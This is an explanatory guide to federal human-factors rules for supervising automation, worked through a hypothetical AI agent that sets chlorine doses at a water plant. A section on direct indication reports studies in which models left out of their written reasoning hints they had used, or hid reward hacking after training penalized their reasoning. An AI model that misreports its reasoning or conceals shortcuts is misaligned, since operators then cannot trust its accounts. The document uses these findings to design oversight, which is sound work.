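According to the NRC, operators should be able to see the automation's current goal, how it is pursuing it, its progress, which inputs it is using and how good those inputs are. They should also be able to see which parts of a shared task are theirs. If the automation's reliability varies by situation, the display should reflect the current situation. The suggested color code is green when conditions match those the designers planned for, yellow when they differ, and red when operators can no longer rely on the automation. At the water plant, the display might turn yellow when the river is muddier than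 anything in the agent's test data.

The section on alerts covers automation that fails to start, important changes in its status, and conditions outside the range in which it works reliably. Messages that need no immediate attention should not interrupt the operator, who should decide when to read them. The automation should also check the operator's entries for slips such as a misplaced decimal point. The NRC extends this checking to how people set up and configure automation, because mistakes there have caused many automation failures.

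### Medical devices: a process and an alarm standard

The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) is marked as nonbinding on its cover. The agency's website now lists an edition dated August 2026 as final. A Federal Register notice of May 29, 2026 announced companion guidance on the human factors information that device makers should submit.

The FDA's guidance mostly describes a process, so makers look to technical standards for more detail. According to an FDA presentation, IEC 62366-1, an international standard from 2015, covers the usability engineering process, the documents that accompany a device, and training. For design elements such as controls and software, the presentation refers readers to another standard, AAMI HE75. So a company could follow IEC 62366-1 and still put eleven colors on a screen, provided its evaluation showed that users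 could cope with them.

Alarms are an exception. IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment, sets an alarm's priority by how bad the harm would be if nobody responded and how soon it would begin. A danger of death has high priority if it develops too fast for anyone to correct by hand or leaves just enough time to do so, and medium priority if it develops more slowly. High-priority alarms use a flashing red light, medium-priority alarms a flashing yellow one, and low-priority alarms a steady yellow or cyan one. Appendix E covers the same subject in one sentence about matching warnings to risk.

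At the water plant, a chlorine overdose that got past the cutoff would have high priority under this scheme. A treatment failure with twelve hours of water left in the tanks would start at medium priority and should rise to high as the tanks empty.

### How much detail to put in the rule

Two inspectors who count the colors on a screen will get the same answer, but they may disagree about whether a control room is "state-of-the-art". A countable requirement also lets a company check its design before paying to build it.

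A drawback of detailed requirements is that they go out of date. Appendix E still requires displays to comply with ANSI/HFS 100-1988, a standard for office computer terminals, although a new edition replaced it in 2007, three years before the FRA adopted the current text. Under Appendix E, designers should also avoid full QWERTY keyboards for data entry. That makes sense for an engineer who enters a train number in a moving cab, but it would be a nuisance at the water plant, where an operator might want to type questions to the agent or record why a proposal was wrong.

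Some detailed rules last well, however. Another section of Part 236 requires a red light, a row of horizontal lights or a horizontal arm for stop. It allows a yellow light for reduced speed and a green light for proceed, and prohibits a single white light. A failed lamp must never make a signal less restrictive than intended. These rules date from 1968, with amendments in 1984, and nobody had to rewrite them for LEDs. They describe what people will understand rather than equipment, as the outdated parts of Appendix E do.

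General wording avoids this problem mainly by moving the detail to guidance, which an agency can revise more easily. The 2026 edition of the NRC's NUREG-0700, which is 622 pages long, makes minor updates to five sections and adds one on how the parts of an interface work together (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026). The wording of Appendix E has not changed since 2010.

Guidance can still become outdated. O'Hara and colleagues do not list the automation section as updated, and several of its guidelines on decision aids come from a 1994 report. One calls for the software to list every rule it used and connect each to a conclusion. Another suggests expressing certainty on a scale from −1 to +1. Both suit the expert systems of that period, which applied rules that programmers had written, but a neural network has no list of rules to display.

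Appendix C to Part 236, which lists standards for checking train control software, partly remedies this by recommending the latest version of each standard unless the rule provides otherwise. The FRA can do this because the list only gives examples. When a federal agency makes an outside standard binding, it has to specify the edition, and later editions do not apply until the agency adopts them.

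The water plant's owners would do best to write binding requirements that state what the operator must be able to do and include a measurable limit. For example, an operator walking up to the screen must be able to tell within ten seconds whether chlorine is flowing. An inspector can time that with a stopwatch, and the requirement will still make sense for a display built in 2040. Details such as contrast ratios and keyboard design belong in guidance with a review date.

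### Why most alarms can be false

GE Vernova, which designs reactors, defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction or other abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". A signal that needs no response is therefore a bad alarm even if it is accurate. Many alarms are also inaccurate, partly for arithmetic reasons.

Suppose 10 of the agent's next 1,000 dose changes are faulty. A separate program checks every change, catches 90 percent of the faulty ones, and flags 5 percent of the correct ones.

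- Real alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False alarms: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5
- Share of alarms that are real: 9 ÷ 58.5, or about 15 percent

An operator who answers every alarm will find nothing wrong more than five times out of six. Sound changes outnumber faulty ones 99 to 1, so false alarms outnumber real ones even though both of the checker's error rates seem low. In general, if *p* is the share of changes that are faulty, *c* the share of those that the checker catches, and *f* the share of sound changes that it flags, the share of alarms that are real is *pc* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

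Catching every faulty change would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 17 percent, while cutting the false-flag rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would raise it to 48 percent. The share falls as the agent improves. If only one change in 1,000 is faulty, fewer than 2 percent of the alarms are real. Operators may therefore stop believing the alarms if a plant upgrades its agent but keeps the old checker.

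Barbara Drew and colleagues, in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), recorded the alarms from patient monitors in five intensive care units at one San Francisco hospital for 31 days. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. They also reviewed 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8 percent of them false. The monitors all came from one maker, and the percentage may differ with other monitors or in other hospitals.

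In control rooms, alarm rates are highest during an accident. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Nobody can read 25 alarms a minute, so at that rate it hardly matters how many are real.

EEMUA, an industry association whose alarm guide is popular with process plants, considers an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes acceptable in steady operation. If the water plant's agent changes the dose once a minute, the checker in the example will produce an alarm about every 17 minutes. That would meet the benchmark, but about 85 percent of the alarms would be false. The plant's requirements should limit both the number of alarms and the share that are false, and set a separate limit for the first ten minutes after something fails. The checker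 could also send its weaker suspicions to a list that the operator reads once an hour, as the NRC's advice on unobtrusive messages suggests.

### Direct indication

Section 53.730 requires "direct indication" of a valve's position, which means the display must show the valve's measured position, not the command sent to it. The valve light at Three Mile Island showed the command. Direct indication usually requires an extra sensor, which is cheap compared with most safety equipment.

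Even an accurate measurement can hide a fault if automation is compensating for it. The NRC gives the example of a leaking tank that an automatic system keeps topping up. The level looks normal until the leak exceeds what the pump can supply, and then the operator has to work out quickly whether the tank or the automation has failed. The NRC therefore recommends a display that shows the automation as well as the equipment it controls. At the water plant, contamination in the river might use up chlorine while the agent raises the dose to hold the residual steady. If the display shows the dose beside the residual, the operator will notice the dose climbing.

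An AI agent creates another problem because it can describe its actions fluently. The operator cannot tell from a message such as "I checked both sensors and lowered the dose" whether the agent checked the sensors or whether the dose went down.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test of how closely models' written reasoning matches what they did. Researchers put hints about the answers into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Both models are now well out of date, and answering test questions is very different from setting a chlorine dose.

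More recent evidence shows how training can make such an account less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were forms of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

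Anyone who judged that model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving while its work got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation that the penalty suppressed them. The experiment was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages do not predict how often a water plant's agent would hide a shortcut. But the result gives a buyer good reason to ask the supplier whether training ever rewarded or penalized the agent for what it wrote in its explanations.

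The NRC's guidelines recommend letting operators ask automation for the basis of its actions. This is still useful because an explanation gives the operator something to check. If the agent cites muddy water, the operator can look at the meter that measures it. But the explanation, like the valve light, is not proof of the plant's condition. Every statement on the screen about that condition should come from an instrument that the agent cannot alter, and the record of the agent's commands should come from the equipment that received them.

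### The approval screen

A supplier's first version of the approval screen might show a single message: "Storm runoff is increasing chlorine demand. I recommend a dose of 3.5 mg/L. Confidence: 94%." A green "Approve" button and a red "Reject" button appear below it. Pressing "Approve" brings up the question "Are you sure?"

The operator has to remember that the present dose is 2.0, and cannot tell whether demand is really increasing. The last question is nearly useless because, as the NRC points out, people tend to see such questions just after making their choice, when they are still happy with it. Someone who is deleting the wrong file will confirm that they want to delete a file. The NRC recommends drawing attention to the goal of the action instead.

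| Part of the screen | First version | Redesigned version | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | The proposed figure only | Present and proposed doses on one bar, with the normal range and alarm limit marked | NRC guideline on checking numerical entries; Appendix E on memory |
| Plant condition | The agent's description | Measured flow, muddiness and chlorine residual, with trends and the status of each sensor | Display list in the eCFR |
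| Reason | Presented as fact | Labeled "agent's explanation", beside the readings that should support it | Direct indication |
| Confidence | "94%" | A color and a word for how closely conditions match the agent's tests | NRC guideline on reliability; Appendix E on color |
| Choices | Approve or reject | Approve, keep the present dose, enter another dose or take manual control, with the expected result of each | NRC guidelines on operation by consent |
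| Confirmation | "Are you sure?" | "Raise the dose by 75 percent to keep chlorine at the outlet near 0.8 mg/L?" | NRC guideline on confirming goals |

Showing everything on the NRC's list at once would break Appendix E's rule against unnecessary information. The top page should therefore show only what the operator needs to make the decision, and the agent's inputs, methods and earlier proposals should be one level down. The NRC recommends the same kind of hierarchy.

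Some protections belong in the software behind the display. The NRC suggests keeping complex or dangerous entries in a holding file until a separate command transfers them to the control system. A proposal in the holding file should also expire, because an approval based on 2 a.m. readings may be wrong by 3 a.m. If an interlock (a device that blocks an action until certain conditions hold) stops a dose change, the change should not go ahead automatically once the conditions are met. The operator should have to request it again. The approve button should not work if the display has failed, since some touch screens have kept accepting input while blank.

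The NRC also recommends limiting how fast an entry can affect the plant, where a slower response does no harm. Suppose the control system lets the dose rise by at most 0.2 milligrams per liter every ten minutes. If someone types 20 instead of 2.0, the dose will take 100 minutes to go from 2 to 4, which leaves time to notice the mistake. Under the same limit, the storm increase from 2.0 to 3.5 would take 75 minutes. The owners would have to check that the dirty water takes at least that long to arrive, or allow a faster rise for proposals that the operator has approved.

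The redesign is most useful when the agent is wrong but its reasoning is plausible. Suppose dirt has fouled the sensor that measures muddiness, so its reading has climbed for two hours while the river stayed clear. The agent's message on the first screen is convincing, and the operator will probably approve it. The new screen shows the rising muddiness reading beside the chlorine residual, which has stayed at 0.8 with no change in dose. If storm water had been using up chlorine for two hours, the residual would have fallen, so the operator has a reason to keep the present dose and test a sample by hand.

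## Test the design with the people who will use it

The redesigned approval screen gives the operator good reason to doubt a proposal based on a fouled sensor. The designers cannot judge whether a tired operator will notice that reason, because they already know which reading is wrong. The plant has to find out by watching operators use the screen.

### The FDA's procedure

The FDA's main human factors guidance covers a manufacturer's work from the first analysis to the final test. The agency revised it on August 3, 2026, for the first time since 2016. According to *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), an article by the consultancy Emergo by UL, the revision modernizes the terminology but does not fundamentally change what the agency expects of a validation test.

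The manufacturer starts with a use-related risk analysis, dividing the use of the device into tasks and working out what users could get wrong in each, why, and what harm could follow. In the 2016 edition of its guidance, the FDA divides the use of a home blood glucose meter into seven tasks, from inserting the test strip to deciding what to do about the result. A team can start from each task and look for possible harms, or from a harm and look for the mistakes that could cause it. The team should also search complaint files and public databases for problems with similar devices.

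The analysis produces a list of critical tasks, chosen only by the severity of the possible harm. A task stays on the list even if a mistake seems unlikely. This is sensible because the FDA warns that use errors often surprise the analysts.

The company then runs formative studies, which are tests of an unfinished design. Participants can try a rough mock-up and say what they are thinking as they use it. The company's own employees can take part, although they may know the device too well to be typical users. When a study reveals a hazard, the FDA prefers a change to the design, then a protective measure such as an interlock or an alert, and only then a warning or more training. Training and manuals are less reliable because people forget what they were taught and may not have the manual with them.

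One of the FDA's examples of a safer design is automating a function that people often get wrong. Bainbridge showed that this can leave someone with the harder task of monitoring the automation. A company that automates such a function should add the monitoring task to its risk analysis.

The last test is human factors validation, in which representative users perform every critical task with the final design in realistic conditions. Company employees can take part only in rare cases. Participants get the same training as real users, then wait an hour to several days so that some of it can fade. They must not think aloud during the test, because people don't do that in normal use. Observers record use errors and close calls, in which a user makes a mistake but recovers before it does harm. They then interview each participant. The FDA wants observations as well as interviews because someone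 who has made several errors may not have noticed any of them.

The company then has to explain every use error. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. Interviews show that the options on the screen confused them and two other participants who made no error. The company redesigns the screen and tests it again. The FDA accepts better training as a remedy only with data showing that it works.

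Some errors can remain. In another example, several participants read the warning but skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger because "that's just not how I do it." A new screen would be unlikely to change that. The test itself causes other errors, as when a participant doesn't check an expiration date because nobody expects a test to use expired parts. A company that attributes many errors to the test may need a more realistic one.

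### What a manufacturer submits

The FDA's companion guidance of May 29, 2026 covers how much of this work to include in an application to sell a device. It took effect on August 1, according to the FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing. The guidance has three categories:

| Category | When it applies | What the company submits |
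|---|---|---|
| 1 | A modified device with no change to its interface, users, uses, setting, training or labeling | A conclusion and a short summary |
| 2 | No critical tasks are new or affected, or there is a good reason not to submit test data | A written rationale |
| 3 | Critical tasks are new or affected, and the FDA needs test data | A full report with a validation test |

Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical* that the FDA added the good reason in Category 2 after the 2022 draft. A company can now argue that its interface is simple, has a history of safe use or already has adequate risk controls. A new lancet for pricking fingers has critical tasks but could go into Category 2, because it is simple and resembles lancets already on sale. An infusion pump whose programming screen changes from monochrome to a color touchscreen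 belongs in Category 3.

The FDA's example for Category 1 is software that detects lesions in the digestive tract. The maker improves the detection algorithm but doesn't change the interface, so a short summary is enough. That seems too lenient as a general rule for AI, because a new algorithm can change how often the software raises a false alarm, and so how much attention doctors pay to it, even if the screen stays the same.

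The categories determine what a company submits, but its duties during design come from the quality system regulation that took effect in February 2026. The regulation incorporates the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, which requires design inputs to include usability requirements. The regulation also requires makers of certain devices to validate their designs and keep records. The FDA does not require a human factors validation test for every device, but it recommends that companies keep their human factors records even if they don't submit them. Lenz thinks inspectors may now look at those records more closely, and advises companies to have test results ready in case a reviewer asks for them.

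### What 15 users can show

The FDA recommends testing a device with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Nurses and patients are separate groups if they perform different tasks or are likely to make different mistakes, in which case the test should include at least 30 people.

If each user has a probability *p* of making a certain error, and users err independently, the chance that at least one of *n* users makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 15 users:

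| Probability that a user makes the error | Chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|
| 30% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 1% | 14% |

An error-free test with 15 users does not show that errors are rare. At 95 percent confidence, the true error rate could still be as high as about 18 percent, or more than one user in six. This limit comes from setting the chance of seeing no errors, (1 − *p*)¹⁵, equal to 0.05 and solving for the error rate *p*.

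The FDA bases its minimum on a 2003 study by Faulkner, who had 60 people use one piece of software and then drew smaller samples from the results. Samples of 15 people found 97 percent of the known problems on average, and the worst found 90 percent. Samples of five averaged 86 percent, but the worst found only 55 percent. The known problems are those found among all 60 people, so these percentages don't account for errors too rare to appear in that group.

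Fifteen users are therefore enough to find most of the common faults in a design, but too few to show that an error is rare. The FDA agrees that the test is mainly qualitative and sets no acceptable error rate.

The difference matters if a safety case relies on people to catch mistakes. Suppose the water plant claims that operators catch nine dangerous doses out of ten. A test in which all 15 operators catch the bad dose would not support that claim, because a miss rate of 18 percent would still be plausible. The plant would need to test 29 operators with no misses, or 46 with one miss. Showing ten bad doses to each of 15 operators would not give 150 independent trials, because an operator who misses the first for lack of understanding will probably miss the rest.

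### Crews on a simulator

Reactor operators work in crews and have to coordinate. The NRC's counterpart to the FDA's final test is integrated system validation. Crews handle normal operation and accidents on a simulator that uses the plant's own screens and procedures. The criteria are in NUREG-0711, the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*.

The people who run the validation must never have worked on the design, though they can work for the same company. The simulator has to reproduce details such as ventilation noise and the delay before a reading updates. Participants should be licensed operators rather than instructors or engineers, and the company should not choose its best crews or anyone who took part in earlier evaluations. The company trains participants until their performance levels off, but not on the test scenarios. Some tests use the smallest crew the plant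 would ever have on shift.

Before the test, the company chooses its measures and a criterion for each. It uses pass/fail measures to decide whether the design is acceptable and diagnostic measures to help explain the result. Diagnostic measures might include workload or situation awareness, which is how well the operators' understanding of the plant matches its real condition. The company has to resolve any problem that a pass/fail measure reveals before it accepts the design, and should generally test the solution in the same way.

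The NRC's measures include the condition of the plant, so they can reveal problems that a count of user errors would miss. For example, a crew can follow every procedure correctly and still fail because the procedures take too long. The NRC's approach is therefore a good model for AI-assisted operation, where the operator and the agent may each act reasonably while the chlorine level drifts out of range.

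NUREG-0711 gives no minimum number of crews for the validation. It warns that participants may perform unusually well because they know someone is watching, and that a simulator may not reproduce the real conflict between safety and production. The company therefore has to allow a margin of error and document the limits of the test. These reviews can take a lot of work, and the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* directs reviewers of Part 53 plants toward the human actions that matter most to safety.

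### Whether the aid helps

A device can pass the FDA's test without improving anyone's decisions. Appendix E does require decision aids to bring a clear benefit, but it doesn't specify how to test for that benefit or with how many users. The obvious method is to compare operators with the aid to operators without it.

The railroad rules cover independent review in more detail. Appendix D to Part 236, in the eCFR, lets a third-party reviewer of a train control product see any document and attend any design meeting that the assessment requires. The reviewer also audits randomly selected pieces of safety-critical software, and of hardware if the FRA directs it. The final report must list any information the reviewer requested but did not get. A city buying an AI agent could write the same terms into its contract.

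Researchers in Sweden ran a comparison of this kind, the MASAI trial, in breast cancer screening. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that process or to one with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others, with the software's findings to help them.

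The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported that result. The detection rates below come from an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
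|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity: share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44 percent, so the AI both saved time and improved decisions, the two benefits the FRA gives as examples.

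The interval cancer result is less decisive. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI (about 82 women against 93), but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial therefore showed that the AI process was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the extra cancers found at screening, and finding them helps a patient only if they would otherwise have caused harm. The expert panel thinks most of them would have, since they were mostly small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes.

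The trial tested a whole arrangement, including the rule for when a second radiologist reads the images. Its results don't automatically apply to other arrangements or to later software. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, for example, describes an arrangement in which two radiologists read every image without seeing the AI's result. The trial also used version 1.7 of its program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1 percent for version 1.7.

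Breast screening is also a favorable case. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the software looks for something specific in an image. For a broader picture, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making a decision. Combining the two helped where people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better.

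The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so the AI systems in them are long out of date. Newer systems are better at many tasks, so adding a person may now make the result worse on more of them. But the experiments measured average performance, and an operator who slightly lowers the quality of routine doses may still be worth having for the rare occasions when the agent makes a serious error.

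Few makers of medical AI have run a trial like the Swedish one. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu and colleagues examined 130 AI devices that the FDA had authorized from 2015 to 2020 and found that 126 had undergone only retrospective studies, which use data collected earlier. A retrospective study can still include users, for example by having doctors read old images. But the evidence for nearly all of these devices came from outside everyday care, where a doctor may be busy or may use the software for something its maker never intended.

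### A test plan for the water plant

The owners cannot run a trial with 100,000 participants, and a dangerous dose may come up only once in several years. They can instead combine smaller tests to answer different questions.

Before connecting the agent to the pumps, the plant does a shadow run. For several months, including at least one stormy season, the agent proposes doses while operators set the real ones without seeing its proposals. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a similar run, in which Google's mammography software processed 9,266 cases at 12 sites without affecting anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to reset the threshold at which the software flagged a case. The agent may likewise need adjusting to this river.

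In formative studies, a few operators try early versions of the approval screen and think aloud. The designers then fix what confused those operators and test the new version with other operators.

To compare the operators with the agent, the supplier replays difficult days from the plant's records on a simulator, some with operators alone, some with the agent alone and some with both. Each operator works some days with the agent and others without it, in varying order. If the agent alone does better than the two together, the owners should find out which approvals or rejections made the results worse. They should not conclude that the plant can do without an operator, because the records probably contain few of the failures that the operator is there to handle.

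**Validation.** Fifteen operators and 15 maintenance technicians use the final design on a simulator, with the operators working at night. A small plant doesn't employ that many people, so the supplier recruits them from other plants and trains them as it would train the buyer's staff. A team that had no part in the design runs the test several days after the training.

| Scenario | Pass |
|---|---|
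| After three hours of sound proposals, a fouled sensor leads the agent to propose a dose of 3.5 mg/L | The operator does not approve it, and tests a sample by hand |
| A real storm makes the river muddy, and the agent correctly proposes 3.5 mg/L | The operator approves it early enough for the dose to rise before the dirty water arrives |
| The chlorine pump runs too fast, and the agent's screen freezes | The operator stops the feed within 60 seconds without using the agent |
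| Treatment stops, with four hours of water left in the tanks | The operator restores treatment before the tanks run dry |
| A phone call interrupts a technician who is calibrating the chlorine sensor | The technician leaves with the sensor reading correctly and the cutoff switched on |

The test includes a real storm because an operator who rejected every proposal would pass the fouled-sensor scenario. The three quiet hours make the test more realistic, but they are a poor substitute for weeks of sensible proposals, and operators who know they are being tested will be looking for something wrong. The miss rate is therefore likely to be higher in actual operation than in the test.

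The owners should decide before the test what they will use the results to show. If the safety case relies on operators to catch nine out of ten bad proposals, they need to test at least 29 operators in the fouled-sensor scenario. A much cheaper option is to rely on the independent cutoff to stop dangerous doses and use the 15 operators only to find faults in the screen.

Suppose four of the 15 approve the dose that the fouled sensor prompted. In the interviews, three of them say they read the agent's explanation first, found it convincing and never looked at the chlorine residual. Changing the display would be a better remedy than mentioning this in training, which the supplier might offer to do. The new display would show the residual first and hide the explanation until the operator has seen it, and 15 new operators would then go through the same scenario.

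## Train, license and keep operators in practice

The 15 operators in the water plant's validation test had trained a few days earlier. In normal work, an operator may face a fouled sensor two years after training and have seen only sound proposals since then. The plant needs a way to check that each of its operators learned the job and can still do it.

The NRC licenses most reactor operators itself. The FRA has railroads certify their own engineers, and the FDA mostly relies on the licenses that doctors and nurses already hold. Before anyone can license or certify an operator, someone has to work out what the operator must be able to do.

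### The systems approach to training

Nuclear plants train operators using the systems approach to training, a method that grew out of American military instruction in the 1970s. Part 55, the NRC's rules for operator licenses, defines it by five elements. The company analyzes the job, derives learning objectives from the analysis, and designs the training around those objectives. It then tests whether trainees have mastered them and revises the training based on how trained people perform at work.

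One job at the water plant is restoring treatment after the cutoff has closed the outlet. The analysis would divide it into finding the cause, testing a sample by hand, running the pumps manually and reopening the outlet. A learning objective might read, "With six hours of water left in the tanks, restore treatment within three hours without using the agent." An instructor can teach to that objective and an examiner can test it, but "understands the chlorination system" is too vague for either purpose. Starting from the job also guards against relying on a supplier's standard course, which may cover every menu in the product but leave out running the pumps by hand.

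The last element, revising the training, is the hardest to keep up when an AI agent does most of the work, because it depends on watching trained people do the task. An operator who has approved 200 sound proposals in a year has given the plant almost no evidence about whether they would reject a bad one. The plant has to create that evidence with simulator sessions and periods of manual control.

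### A license for each reactor operator

Under Part 55, the NRC licenses each operator to work at a particular plant. Applicants take a written examination and an operating test, part of it on a simulator. The license lasts six years. During that time, operators go through a requalification program at least every 24 months, with a written examination each time and an operating test every year.

An operator must also work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep the license active. Anyone who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under a licensed operator's direction before returning to duty. These minimums keep operators familiar with the plant but don't ensure manual practice, because an operator could spend all seven shifts watching automatic systems hold the reactor steady. Operators get manual practice through requalification, whose default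 exercises include controlling the feedwater by hand and responding to a loss of coolant. A company can replace the default list with a program based on the systems approach if the NRC approves.

The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) reports that the agency has already merged its questions on general reactor fundamentals into each plant's own written examination. The agency has also tied the grading of mistakes on the operating test more closely to their importance for safety.

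The NRC is proposing more changes to Part 55, which its *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* (docket NRC-2025-1138) lists among the rules it would affect. The agency planned to publish the proposal in April 2026, then in June, and announced it in September. According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), the NRC said the proposal would "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff," which could cover anything from the scheduling of examinations to the number of shifts. After the 30-day comment period, the NRC had about six weeks at most before the executive order's deadline of November 23. Companies should check the quarterly minimum and the examination schedule against the current text before relying on them.

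### Examinations that the employer runs

Part 53's general license covers operators at plants whose safety case credits no human action, and it gives the employer much more to do. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*, in a copy from May 2026, requires these operators to be qualified to start a shutdown, direct maintenance staff, judge whether equipment is operable, keep radioactive releases within limits and notify the authorities. The list does not include controlling the reactor by hand to prevent an accident, although a plant's own job analysis can add tasks.

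The Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* sets out the training rules (text as of August 6, 2026). The company must use the systems approach to training and write both an initial and a requalification examination. The NRC must approve these programs and can send someone to watch the examinations. An operator who fails or misses requalification comes off duty until they complete any necessary retraining and pass a retake.

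Under Part 53, the company proposes how often to hold requalification examinations. The rule also has no equivalent of the seven-shifts-a-quarter minimum. It requires a "proficiency program" that keeps operators familiar with their duties and the state of the plant, and includes steps to restore proficiency after a lapse. The rule gives NRC reviewers no number for judging whether a proposed interval is short enough. This is tolerable at a reactor that stays safe without its operators, but the water plant needs a fixed minimum because it relies on someone to restore treatment within twelve hours.

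The simulator requirements are worth copying. A reactor responds differently as its fuel changes, so the simulator must model the plant's most recent fuel load. The company must also keep testing the simulator and either correct any discrepancy or justify leaving it. The equivalent at the water plant would be a simulator that runs the same version of the agent as the plant. If the supplier updates the agent at the plant in March but waits until September to update it in the simulator, operators will spend six months learning when to distrust a version the plant no longer uses.

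The company must also keep each operator's examinations and answers for as long as the operator works there. With those records, a plant can compare how an operator handled a problem in their first year and in their fifth.

### Locomotive engineers and their railroads

*Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers*, Part 240 of the federal railroad rules, sets minimums for training, testing and monitoring, and each railroad writes its own program to meet them. Under the February 2026 text, a program is considered approved 30 days after filing unless the FRA objects. By contrast, the NRC must explicitly approve a Part 53 training program.

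An engineer's certificate lasts up to three years. Each year, the railroad observes the engineer at work and gives at least one unannounced test. The requirements for continuing education are looser. As of August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations lets railroads choose the subjects, length, teaching method and frequency, as long as they explain how their engineers will stay knowledgeable.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers* (2026), a final rule scheduled for publication on April 28, changes requirements for paperwork and discipline more than for skill. Railroads can issue certificates electronically and no longer print the engineer's year of birth on them. A railroad that revokes a certificate must give findings of fact and the basis for them. If the dispute reaches an administrative hearing, the railroad always carries the burden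 of proof. The FRA was previously a mandatory party to these hearings but can now choose whether to take part.

Three labor organizations supported the findings of fact and the burden of proof, but wanted the FRA to stay in the hearings as a check on the railroads. The FRA replied that the hearing officer is responsible for fairness, and that the agency sometimes sides with the railroad. It added that fewer than one percent of revocations had led to a hearing request in recent years. The low rate makes the change less important, but it doesn't show that engineers who didn't request a hearing thought their treatment was fair.

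Requiring findings of fact would be useful wherever an AI system advises the person who takes the blame. Suppose the water plant suspends an operator for approving a bad dose. To write proper findings, a manager would have to establish what was on the screen, which sensors were wrong and how long the operator had to decide. The manager might well find that the screen led the operator to make the mistake.

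In May 2026, the Federal Railroad Administration proposed to rescind a 2024 rule requiring railroads to certify maintenance staff who work on signals. The agency had estimated that the rule would cost $9.4 million over ten years and bring $2.9 million in benefits, excluding unquantified benefits such as less environmental damage and fewer train delays. Rescinding the rule would not end all training for these workers, because the PTC rules have their own training requirements for anyone who maintains PTC equipment.

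### When the train drives itself

The PTC training rules, as printed in the October 2016 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, cover maintenance staff, dispatchers, train crews, track workers and their direct supervisors. Employers must start with a formal task analysis that includes ways the system could fail and what each person should do if it does. They must also state the success rate they want from the training. Nobody may do a PTC task alone before passing an examination on it.

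Employers have to provide regular refresher training, except in basic skills that people keep sharp through frequent use. This exception is sensible, but it means a railroad has to review its refresher courses whenever it automates a task. Once a machine does the braking, for example, an engineer no longer gets the practice that justified leaving braking out of the courses.

Section 236.1047(c) deals with full automatic operation, in which the control system drives the train instead of only braking it to prevent an accident. The railroad must then:

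1. identify every hazard that it expects the engineer to deal with;
2. turn those hazards into failure scenarios, including a return to fully manual driving;
3. train engineers for all the scenarios and for driving under manual control; and
4. keep their manual skills up with regular practice.

To stay in practice, engineers must start and stop the train by hand on "an appropriate number of trips." They must also drive manually for a four-hour work period, spend at least four hours in a Type I simulator (a working replica of a locomotive cab), or use another method that the FRA approves after the railroad has consulted the employees' representatives. *Training specific to locomotive engineers and other operating personnel*, a parallel section of the Code of Federal Regulations for other computer-based train control, had the same four-hour simulator option in January 2025.

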